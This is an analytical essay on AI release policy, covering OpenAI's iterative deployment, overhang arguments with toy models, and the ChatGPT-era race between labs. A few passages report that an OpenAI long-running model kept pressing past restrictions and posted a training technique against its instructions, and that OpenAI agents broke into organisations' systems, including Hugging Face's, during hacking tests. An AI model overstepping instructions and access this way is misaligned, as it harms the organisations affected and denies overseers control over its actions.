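| March 2024 | Altman's interview with Fridman | The strategy gets the world to take AGI seriously |

Preparing policymakers was a stated aim by January 2023, before most of the political response to ChatGPT. But OpenAI did not give this reason for releasing GPT-3 in 2020, when it cited revenue, access and control over misuse. Altman applied the later reason to earlier decisions when he told Fridman that OpenAI had talked about every model since GPT-1 partly to give the world time. His confusion in January 2023 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI launched ChatGPT to alert people to AI progress. The company wanted policymakers to be informed but apparently did not foresee which release would inform them.

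OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release models. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* says the company's March 2025 preference for hands-on learning fitted its business strategy well. This is a reason to check OpenAI's claims against outside evidence, but it doesn't mean the policy is unsound.

### From feedback to better safety methods

Finding a fault improves safety only if developers can fix it and the fix still works on stronger models. OpenAI's work on GPT-3 illustrates the first condition. The company found that academic test sets often didn't reflect the risks it saw in practice, so it built its own classifiers to detect material such as hate speech or content about self-harm. It then used them to filter the training data for later models.

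Its other example from 2022 is weaker, because customer feedback confirmed that the method was useful but did not prompt it. Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions. But OpenAI had begun that work to further long-term research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

After its long-running model misbehaved in 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations involved with new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the same kind of incident, so the replay didn't test how well they would work on a new kind.

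In March 2025, OpenAI warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This proved true of the long-running model. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, and years of experience with them had not led OpenAI to test properly for a model that would keep trying. thezvi criticised the 2025 statement for assuming too confidently that progress would be continuous. If abilities sometimes jump, developers may learn little about the next model from the current one.

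OpenAI called for "embracing uncertainty" and learning from deployment. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from superintelligent AI, disagreed. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, the obvious response to uncertainty is to wait until one knows how to build it safely. OpenAI answers that theory alone can't reveal how to do that. Both can be right about different systems. Deployment is a sensible way to learn about a model whose worst mistakes are survivable, but a company needs another way to decide whether its next model is one of those.

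This dispute is older than the 2025 statement. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, written by a critic who had read a draft of the 2023 essay, criticizes Altman for rewording passages to accommodate other views without engaging enough with the arguments. OpenAI did write in the essay that safety progress must increase relative to progress in capability, which gives a standard for judging the policy. There is no agreed way to measure that ratio, so the individual successes above don't show whether OpenAI is meeting its own standard.

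### Objections and replies

A chatbot's release can also harm people who never chose to use it. OpenAI recognised this in 2022, when it observed that fully automated copywriting could benefit those producing the content while damaging the wider information ecosystem. By late 2026 there were more dramatic cases, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into several organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. At a conference in November, Altman called such incidents lessons in a learning process and said that the only known way to make the technology safe was to face reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report.

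Altman had answered the general complaint a month earlier, saying that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*. His reply addresses whether the benefits outweigh the harms, but not who should decide that, and in 2023 OpenAI had itself called for public consultation on major decisions. Holding models back would not fully meet the objection either, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, which involved an unreleased model.

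Small steps may also make danger feel normal. Some observers of GPT-4's successive upgrades suspected that a single jump to a much stronger model would have made people stop and reconsider, and that a series of modest improvements did not. The simplest reply is that OpenAI may have had nothing larger to release. Software companies routinely ship small updates when progress is incremental. OpenAI noted in 2025 that AI had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, and that daily life had mostly carried on. OpenAI saw this as a sign that society adapts, but a critic could see it as complacency. Distinguishing adaptation from complacency would require evidence about actual preparations or psychological experiments on gradual change.

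Another drawback is that releases can speed up AI development. A popular product brings in money and shows rivals what is possible, which may bring dangerous systems closer. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the 2023 plan, Scott Alexander grants that people can prepare better when change is gradual and they have concrete AIs to think about, but he weighs this against the preparation time lost to faster development. A copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, adds that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon but develop slowly, partly because less unused computing power would then be available for a sudden jump. Even if they were right about computing power, releases help only if people learn more in the extra months of warning than they lose to the faster pace. OpenAI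 had listed an accelerating race among its reasons to change course, so ChatGPT's effect on rivals is a test of the policy by OpenAI's own standard.

Nobody can recall published weights, and on this point OpenAI has moved towards its critics. In 2023 it still listed open-sourcing as one way it would promote the use of AI. By March 2025 it wrote that anyone sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious party could modify them. A company that hosts its model avoids much of this problem because it can withdraw access, but it can't take back what others have already learned. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's long-running model went against its instructions and posted a training technique to a public contest. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

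The case for iterative deployment weakens if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. OpenAI can still find faults and improve its safeguards through internal use, as it did in 2026, but the public and its institutions cannot adapt to a model they have never seen, and are unlikely to pay it much attention. Internal models are already changing how fast OpenAI works. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, and that agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting that staff used to do for one another. Limited access for trusted users would inform some officials, and announcements would inform more people, but less well. Neither would give society the direct experience that Altman had contrasted with building AGI in a basement.

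In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI maintained that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI but also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Release policy cannot provide such limits. Iterative deployment offers a way to move carefully from one model to the next, but it includes no rule for deciding when to stop.

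## Whether holding models back stores up a larger jump

People who argue against slowing AI down often warn that a delay only stores up progress, which then arrives all at once. They call this stored-up progress an overhang, and use the word for at least four things. A compute overhang is computing power that developers could be using to train or run a much stronger model. Unused algorithmic ideas are better methods that researchers have found, or could easily find, but haven't yet built into a large model. A capability overhang is the set of abilities that existing models have but users haven't discovered or put to work. The fourth is the public-internal gap, the lead of unreleased models over released ones.

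A company that withholds a finished model while training the next one affects these differently from a company that stops training but keeps releasing what it has.

| Overhang | If the company delays a release but keeps training | If the company pauses training but keeps releasing |
|---|---|---|
| Unused computing power | Little direct effect | Grows while factories keep making chips |
| Unused algorithmic ideas | Outsiders find and test fewer of them | Grows while research continues |
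| Unused abilities of existing models | Users start exploring later | Shrinks as users catch up |
| Public-internal gap | Grows | Shrinks |

Withholding a model leaves few chips idle because the company can use them for its next training run. Withholding also frees the chips that would have served the new model's customers, and the company would easily find uses for those. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that frontier developers feared they had secured too little computing power for the surge in demand.

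The effect on ideas is less obvious. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, gives an example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It didn't spread widely at first, partly because it worked poorly on GPT-3 and partly because few people had access to the model.

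### Toy example 1: eighteen months of silence

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 10 points a year on some scale, regardless of what the company releases. If the company releases its best model every quarter, the public sees steps of 2.5 points. If it waits 18 months between releases, the public sees a single step of 15 points.

The public ends up with the same model either way, but the long silence makes the step to it six times as large and leaves outsiders less aware of what exists in the meantime. The gap between the public and internal models averages 1.25 points with quarterly releases and 7.5 with the long silence.

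In practice, a company with nothing new to sell would probably earn less and learn less from users. If its progress fell to 8 points a year, the step would be 12 points, and the public would end up 3 points below the level it would have reached with quarterly releases. The step would shrink to the size of a quarterly one only if progress fell to about 1.7 points a year. A long gap between releases will therefore almost always make the visible step larger, even if it slows the company down. The company can make the step less surprising by announcing results from the unreleased model, as Anthropic did with the Riemann hypothesis. Whether AI's actual abilities jump depends on what happens to training.

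### The argument as Altman and Christiano made it

Altman's version, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, is about training. It is why many at OpenAI prefer an early AGI with a slow takeoff (takeoff is the period in which much stronger systems follow the first AGI). If AGI comes early, its developer will probably already be using most of the computing power it can get, and will have to wait for more chips before building something much stronger. If AGI comes ten years later, chips will be cheaper and more plentiful, and the developer could scale it up almost at once.

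In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz add that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the compute overhang. They also think that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. But they acknowledge that even if both points are true, an early AGI might not be the safest path, because other safety gains might be larger.

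None of this directly supports releasing models, since a company could train powerful models early and keep them secret. Releases matter to Altman's argument mainly because they bring in money for training.

Christiano's argument bears more directly on release policy. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano worried that if they spent only millions on agents, systems that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, a little more investment could produce a sudden improvement. Developing agents early would use up the easy improvements while models were still fairly weak, leaving fewer for later, when companies would invest more anyway. Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, later progress would be slower by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

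He thought investment in general worked partly the same way. If AI companies bought every available graphics processor, they could train bigger models the next year. A further increase would have to wait for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories.

Christiano was defending publishing information about what models can do, and he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents. He also thought that slower progress later would probably offset some of the speedup from faster software progress, but that more or better chips would bring later progress forward even further.

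### Whether chips and research would keep growing

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 post, disputes the idea that everything else would carry on as before if training paused. It argues that chipmakers would expect fewer sales and invest less in designs and factories, companies would fund less research, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would then have less stored-up progress to draw on when training resumed. The post adds that a pause gains time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it.

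One commenter replied with an estimate for a three-year pause. Three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times better than the last, would provide 64 times as much computing power per dollar. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64 and bigger budgets a factor of 8, so the first model after the pause could use

$$64\times 64\times 8\approx 32{,}800$$

times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. This is too high even on the commenter's own assumptions. Nvidia's 4090 card came out two years after the 3090, and at that rate hardware would improve eightfold in three years. If algorithms improved equally fast, the total would be 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. That would still be an enormous jump, but it assumes that budgets keep doubling every year while companies can't train larger models, which is exactly what the original post disputes.

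Some evidence suggests that a pause would reduce investment. Fortune (2025) argued that AI's economic promise justifies the high price of advanced chips, and that investment in making them would become unsustainable without that promise. In November 2026 a market crash wiped out some $3 trillion. Some commentators blamed the prospect of AI regulation after the US midterm elections. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, instead blamed weak revenue expectations, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. On either explanation, a pause would damage the expectations that investment depends on. But AI companies were still training and releasing models during the crash, so it can't be used to estimate how much a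 pause would reduce chip building.

The fall in chip supply could also come late. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time for Meta's Hyperion data centre at four to five years, and the time to significantly upgrade a chip factory at about two. During a one-year pause, companies would probably finish many projects already under construction. Commenters on the 2023 post thought a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs. Companies would still want chips to run existing models, and researchers would still improve algorithms on smaller models.

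There is little historical support for a large rebound. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger describes looking through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event interrupted progress, an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not rise significantly until 1963. Jet engines had improved in the meantime, and jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly over the next two years, though not quite to the old trend. The discussion under the LessWrong copy of the article includes a possible second case, the US navy between the wars, but the other great powers' navies showed no similar pattern.

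Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the interruption in record-breaking didn't hold engines back. AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI would be more likely to slow improvement in chips, its most important input. AI Impacts also points out that governments rarely lift a ban completely. After a temporary halt to recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, scientists resumed them under strict guidelines. Both points make a full rebound in AI less likely. Heninger's search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because it doesn't count how many of the technologies were interrupted from outside. If only a few were, finding no clear rebound among them is not very surprising.

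### Toy example 2: a one-year pause in training

Suppose the largest training run uses 1 unit of computing power when a one-year pause begins, and the computing power usable for training normally quadruples each year. Without a pause, the largest run would reach 4 units after one year and 16 after two, with each quarter's largest run about 1.4 times the size of the last. If investment falls, usable computing power only doubles in one year, and the result depends on when that slow year comes.

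| Case | Growth in the first year | Growth in the second year | Jump when training resumes | Largest run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4× | 4× | None | 16 units |
| Pause, investment holds | 4× | 4× | 4× | 16 units |
| Pause, investment falls at once | 2× | 4× | 2× | 8 units |
| Pause, investment falls a year late | 4× | 2× | 4× | 8 units |

If investment holds, the pause replaces a year of small steps with one fourfold jump, and developers immediately return to the path they would have followed without it. If investment falls at once, the jump is only twofold, so training resumes at 2 units instead of 4, and developers stay six months behind the no-pause path even after growth recovers. They have then made up half of the one-year delay, the same fraction as in Christiano's guess about agents.

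Long lead times make the last row plausible for a short pause. Developers would get the full fourfold jump and a lasting six-month delay, so critics could be right that investment falls but wrong that the jump shrinks. Methods that researchers found but didn't use during the pause could enlarge the jump further. If those methods doubled the value of each unit, the fourfold jump would amount to an eightfold one.

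### Altman's search for more chips

In 2023 Altman argued that AGI should arrive while spare computing power was scarce. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip manufacturing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call his argument an excuse in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that Altman's rush to build more hardware revealed it to be "hollow".

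The charge is mostly right. Buying and using existing chips leaves fewer spare, but building more factories increases the supply available when AGI arrives. A defender could reply that chips aren't spare if developers put every new one straight to work, but that changes the argument. Altman argued that takeoff would be slow because developers would have trouble getting many more chips quickly, and a much larger chip industry would make that easier.

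Altman wrote in his 2023 essay for OpenAI that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. But such a limit would create a compute overhang unless chip production slowed as well.

Altman's inconsistency doesn't prove the argument wrong, but Yudkowsky and Soares object to it on separate grounds. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon let a thousand smarter AIs run. If training needs far more hardware than running the finished model, finishing a training run would also free enough hardware to run many copies. In both cases a jump could happen without a pause beforehand, so scarce chips would give less protection than Altman expected.

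### OpenAI's "capability overhang" in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI began using the term "capability overhang" to argue for wider and deeper use of AI. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, who runs the company's programme for governments, described it as a gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. These are different gaps, and OpenAI's data mostly measure differences between users.

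OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem, used by subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus plan. Power users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many as the median user. They used almost three times as many per message, which implies that they also sent two to three times as many messages. The gap therefore reflects both how often people used ChatGPT and how demanding their requests were. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber, even without counting their use of its coding tool, Codex.

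Many business users had also never tried some of the tools available to them. Among ChatGPT Enterprise users active in a given month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Leading countries used three times as much reasoning per subscriber as lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, but OpenAI cautioned that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen.

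These figures show that people use AI very unevenly, but not how much the typical user is missing. Someone who wants a recipe may not need long reasoning. The comparisons between users also come from a single period, so they can't establish OpenAI's claim that the gap is widening. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote that month that experience and execution were closing the gap. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it was offering governments programmes to increase AI use.

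Abilities that are available but little used can still produce a real jump. The surprise at ChatGPT and the sudden spread of reasoning models among free users after GPT-5's launch both involved abilities much like those already available to outsiders. Releasing models early had not removed this overhang of unused abilities, and releasing them more often could enlarge it if each new model arrives before users have explored the last.

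### The premises that decide the matter

If a company delays a release but keeps training, the compute argument is a weak reason to release sooner. The case for releasing sooner then depends on whether outsiders would use the intermediate models to prepare. If they would mostly ignore those models, as many people ignored the model behind ChatGPT, the delay does less harm. The size of the eventual jump also depends on how much the company relies on its own models to make progress. Requiring a wait before internal use, as some people proposed in late 2026, could slow that progress and make the jump smaller.

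For a pause in training, the disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let $f$ be the fraction of the delay that faster progress later gives back, and let $v$ be the value of a year with much more powerful AI, measured in present years. A one-year pause gains a year now and loses $f$ years later, so its net value is

$$1-fv.$$

If investment doesn't fall, as in the second row of the example above, $f$ is 1, and the pause does harm whenever later time is worth more than present time. If investment falls enough to halve the rebound, $f$ is 0.5, and the pause breaks even when $v$ is 2. Christiano guessed in 2023 that an extra day with very powerful systems was probably worth about twice as much for technical safety work as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. When estimates are this close to break-even, people who disagree slightly about investment or the value of later research can reach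 opposite conclusions about a pause.

The value of $v$ depends on whether lessons from stronger but still safe models apply to dangerous ones. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* identifies this as the main source of disagreement, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that building smarter AIs as soon as possible would teach people how to make them safe. Even someone who agrees with Christiano should expect $v$ to fall as AI improves, because the later period he wanted to lengthen will eventually arrive. As $v$ falls, slowing down becomes more attractive even by the logic of the overhang argument. Altman's 2023 essay allowed for this by suggesting that developers might need to slow down together at critical junctures. He told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI was open to slowing its development, possibly alongside other companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's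 *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

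## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the race between companies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using technology that was already nearly a year old. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* traces that technology to InstructGPT, released that January, and notes that OpenAI already had a far more capable model by the time ChatGPT launched. Outsiders could already use the underlying model through OpenAI's API, so the launch mainly changed access and visibility. The free chatbot had more than 30 million users within two months. Because rivals can't have been reacting to much of a technical advance, ChatGPT is an unusually good case for studying whether the timing of a release speeds up competition.

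### Why OpenAI launched early

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, an executive instead told staff to release a chatbot built on an older model within two weeks. Insiders told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that some executives feared a rival would upstage them before GPT-4 was out, and hoped that feedback on the older model would help them improve the new one. Picciano (2023) reprinted Roose's column in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*

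Reuters later identified the rival as Anthropic. Four people told its reporters that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot prompted Altman to order a competing product as fast as possible, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

Two members of the team, Christina Kim and Liam Fedus, put less emphasis on competition. In Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), a copy of an article from The Verge, they recall colleagues who wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished. They say co-founder John Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release, and he and Altman both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Their account is compatible with Reuters', since Altman could have wanted both to reach the public and to beat Anthropic.

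An email sent two months before ChatGPT's release supports the competitive motive. On 1 October 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to raise money. The email came out in the court case Musk v. Altman (quoted in Willison, 2026). It was about a different model, but it shows that Altman was timing releases against rivals.

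Three months after ChatGPT's launch, MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) described a "gold rush" of companies and investors into language models, so he was wrong if he expected ChatGPT to discourage rivals too.

### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but held it back for safety research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV that he had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had started the race, Anthropic felt free to join and launched Claude in March 2023. Amodei thought the delay had probably given the world a few more months, and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

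A gain of a few months is plausible if Anthropic would otherwise have launched in the middle of 2022. But if Reuters' sources are right, rumours about the unreleased Claude led OpenAI to bring its public chatbot forward by roughly three and a half months, from about March 2023 to the end of November 2022. Although Claude was not on the market, Anthropic had not kept it secret from OpenAI, the company most likely to react. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were.

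### What Google and Microsoft did

Several products followed within four months of ChatGPT. Their dates look like a chain of reactions, but the evidence for each link differs.

| Release or announcement | Date | Evidence that a rival affected the timing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Insiders say that OpenAI rushed it out for fear of rivals |
| Google announces Bard | 6 February 2023 | Google reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and hurried its AI products |
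| Microsoft announces a new Bing | 7 February 2023 | Mostly the date |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Little; OpenAI had planned it for early 2023 before it launched ChatGPT |
| Claude | March 2023 | Amodei says that Anthropic waited for another company to go first |

Google's reaction is the best documented. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the company had an internal chatbot before ChatGPT, the one a Google engineer believed was sentient. He credited OpenAI because "they put it out first", NDTV reported in 2025. On 1 February 2023, Fortune still described Google as more cautious than OpenAI about who could use its AI, despite growing pressure to compete with Microsoft. Five days later Google announced Bard, which was at first available only to a small group of testers.

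The hurry also affected safety reviews. Google created a fast track, called a "green lane", to get products through internal review sooner. The New York Times interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers across the industry and concluded that companies had set safety worries aside "at least for the moment" (quoted in New Savanna, 2023). Pichai instead recalls being excited because he "knew the window had shifted", according to The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*. He was looking back after three years and, as chief executive, had reason to describe excitement rather than alarm, but in both accounts ChatGPT changed when Google acted.

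It is harder to tell whether Microsoft was reacting to ChatGPT. According to Neuron Makers, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI soon after ChatGPT's success, and the new Bing was already running on GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI announced that model. Microsoft may have planned a search product around GPT-4 regardless of how ChatGPT did. It presented the new Bing a day after Google announced Bard, but that timing doesn't show whether either company was reacting to the other.

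OpenAI intended to release GPT-4 and some chatbots in early 2023 regardless of ChatGPT, and that launch would probably have alarmed Google just as much. On this reasoning, ChatGPT started the race about three and a half months early, which is a much smaller effect than people imply when they say that ChatGPT caused the race. The effect would be larger if OpenAI's schedule had slipped, which is easy to imagine for a company with no visible competitor.

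Once the race had begun, companies also held finished models back for less time. OpenAI had spent six months on GPT-4's safety before launching it. After that, according to Obsolete, companies began releasing new models almost as soon as they had trained them, and the gap between their internal and public models narrowed quickly. Rivalry is the obvious explanation, but companies now had paying customers, which would have given them a reason to release sooner even without rivals.

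### The GPT-4 acceleration forecast

OpenAI knew before GPT-4's launch that the release might speed up its rivals, and it tried to estimate by how much. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and faster AI timelines. OpenAI cited this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work.

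OpenAI then recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the deployment, such as its timing, the communications strategy and the way OpenAI sold the model, might affect concrete indicators of acceleration. It chose them for their numerical track record in forecasting competitions, so they were experts at prediction but not necessarily at AI. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

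OpenAI released GPT-4 without the further delay, which would have pushed the launch to about mid-September. A delay by OpenAI alone would not have been enough, because Microsoft had already put the model into Bing.

OpenAI also cautioned that a quiet publicity strategy may achieve little when a release makes new abilities easy to use, which it had learned from recent deployments. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had launched as a modest research preview. Altman tried to dampen the excitement afterwards. Roose reported that he asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to delete a tweet saying that ChatGPT had reached two million users. People familiar with Altman's views said he feared a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations, but they did not mention a race.

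In a separate analysis of international stability, OpenAI found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed factors that could intensify acceleration, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, export control agreements and scientists passing on know-how.

The forecast is the closest thing to a direct estimate of how a release affects competition, but it is hard to use. OpenAI, which called the method experimental, published the direction of the predictions but not their size, the number of forecasters or the indicators. The size matters because a six-month delay would be hard to justify if it slowed rivals by only a week, but might be worthwhile if it slowed them by five months. Nobody can check the prediction either, because only one of the two schedules happened. Forecasters with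 excellent records on questions whose outcomes can be checked may be much worse at questions like this one.

OpenAI released GPT-4 despite a forecast that waiting would help, a month after listing an unsafe race among its reasons to change course. It could reasonably have judged that the benefits of releasing it outweighed those of waiting, but the system card doesn't include that comparison.

### Restraint as a costly signal

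In October 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, published *Decoding Intentions*, which looks at how AI companies and governments can make their promises believable. Anybody can promise to be careful. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through. CSET distinguishes four mechanisms:

- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
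- Sunk costs: spending money at the start, for instance on test facilities.
- Installment costs: accepting a price that falls due later, as with continuing verification of a system.
- Reducible costs: paying at the start for something that may earn the money back, such as more interpretable models.

*Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's delay as an example of installment costs. By holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, Anthropic gave up future revenue and showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. The paper considers OpenAI's attempt to signal caution less effective. Researchers welcomed the GPT-4 system card, but ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had already sent a much stronger signal. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that it was still unclear how well such signalling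 by companies was working.

A small model shows when a delay can work as a signal. Suppose that holding a model back costs a company $L$ in lost revenue and earns it $R$ in reputation. A company that truly worries about a race also gains $S$, the value it places on not starting one. The worried company holds back if $R+S>L$, and an indifferent company does so only if $R>L$. Observers can tell them apart when

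$$R<L<R+S.$$

An obvious objection to CSET's argument is that hardly anybody knew of Anthropic's restraint at the time. Even if a company holds a model back because it cares about $S$, outsiders can't learn anything from a delay they don't know about. In 2022, the policymakers CSET wants to inform did not know that Claude existed. OpenAI apparently did hear of it, and took it as a sign that a competing product was coming. Restraint disclosed later is also easier to fake, since any company with an unfinished product can say it was being careful.

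The credibility of a signal also depends on how much the company expects to lose when it decides. Few people foresaw the success of ChatGPT that makes Anthropic's sacrifice look enormous, so Anthropic may have given up much more than it meant to. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped in 2022, Meta had taken down another system, Galactica, after three days, and some OpenAI employees thought that a chatbot built on an old model might seem boring. Amodei, who is hardly a neutral witness, says that he could see the models' power at the time, which would make the expected loss larger.

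The study soon had consequences at OpenAI, because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. In an email seen by the New York Times, Altman complained that the study had put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, as Futurism reported. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the New Yorker had a single source for the claim that Altman then set directors against one another to remove Toner.

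The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner says that matters came to a head after the study appeared (Fortune, 2024), but she has also said that the press overplayed the study's role and that the directors had lost trust in Altman over years. She also complained that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI rejected her account of the dismissal, citing a later review (ITPro, *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*). The failure to tell the board is easier to understand if OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT, but the directors still had no chance to consider how rivals would respond.

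### Release dates in 2025 and 2026

Companies kept reacting to one another. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own as Google's Gemini models gained ground (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Some reactions changed what companies worked on as well as when they released it. Around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, three people told Reuters. A year later Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI shifted resources to its own coding product, Codex. Redirected research is arguably stronger evidence of faster competition than a hurried launch, because it affects which abilities companies develop next.

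Release dates alone are much weaker evidence. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told Reuters that people now bet on OpenAI following every Anthropic release, and vice versa. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) covers 30 frontier releases, eight of them from Anthropic. The median Anthropic release came a week after a rival's.

A week sounds like a prompt reply, but chance could produce much the same figure. If rivals release models at random, on average once every $m$ days, the median time since the last release is

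$$m\ln 2\approx 0.69\,m.$$

If rivals released a model every ten days on average, the median gap would be one week even if Anthropic ignored their releases when timing its own. If they released one every three weeks, which was the industry's average pace between late 2022 and August 2025 by Björkegren's count, the median gap would be about two weeks. With only eight releases, chance would still reduce the median to a week roughly one time in ten.

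The same paper models two companies that each choose when to release. They never release in the same month, and they take turns in the lead. When a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of annual revenue, each company follows its rival after one or two months, and the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. When it costs 4% to 6%, they wait five or six months, and the lead changes only two or three times a year. Anything that makes releases more expensive, including a long period of testing, would therefore make them less frequent. A cartel would release less often than the competitors do, but a planner who wanted the greatest economic benefit would release more often, so the model doesn't imply that competitors release too often. A planner who also counted accidents might choose differently.

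*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a burst of releases early in 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Zhipu's GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attributes it to implicit coordination around the Lunar New Year. Chinese companies do have a reason to launch when so many of their users are online, and each may expect the others to do the same. But that reason hardly applies to the American models, and companies pursuing the same holiday audience would release models at about the same time even without reacting to one another. Release dates alone can't show which explanation is right, but internal messages like Altman's 2022 email could.

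Developers outside the large companies also have a reason to hurry, even without billion-dollar valuations at stake. *Racing to Release* (2026) studies models on Hugging Face that developers adapted from existing open ones. Models released longer after their base model tended to get fewer likes from users, even after adjusting for the models' potential. However, likes are a small reward, and this adjustment may miss differences in quality.

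### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

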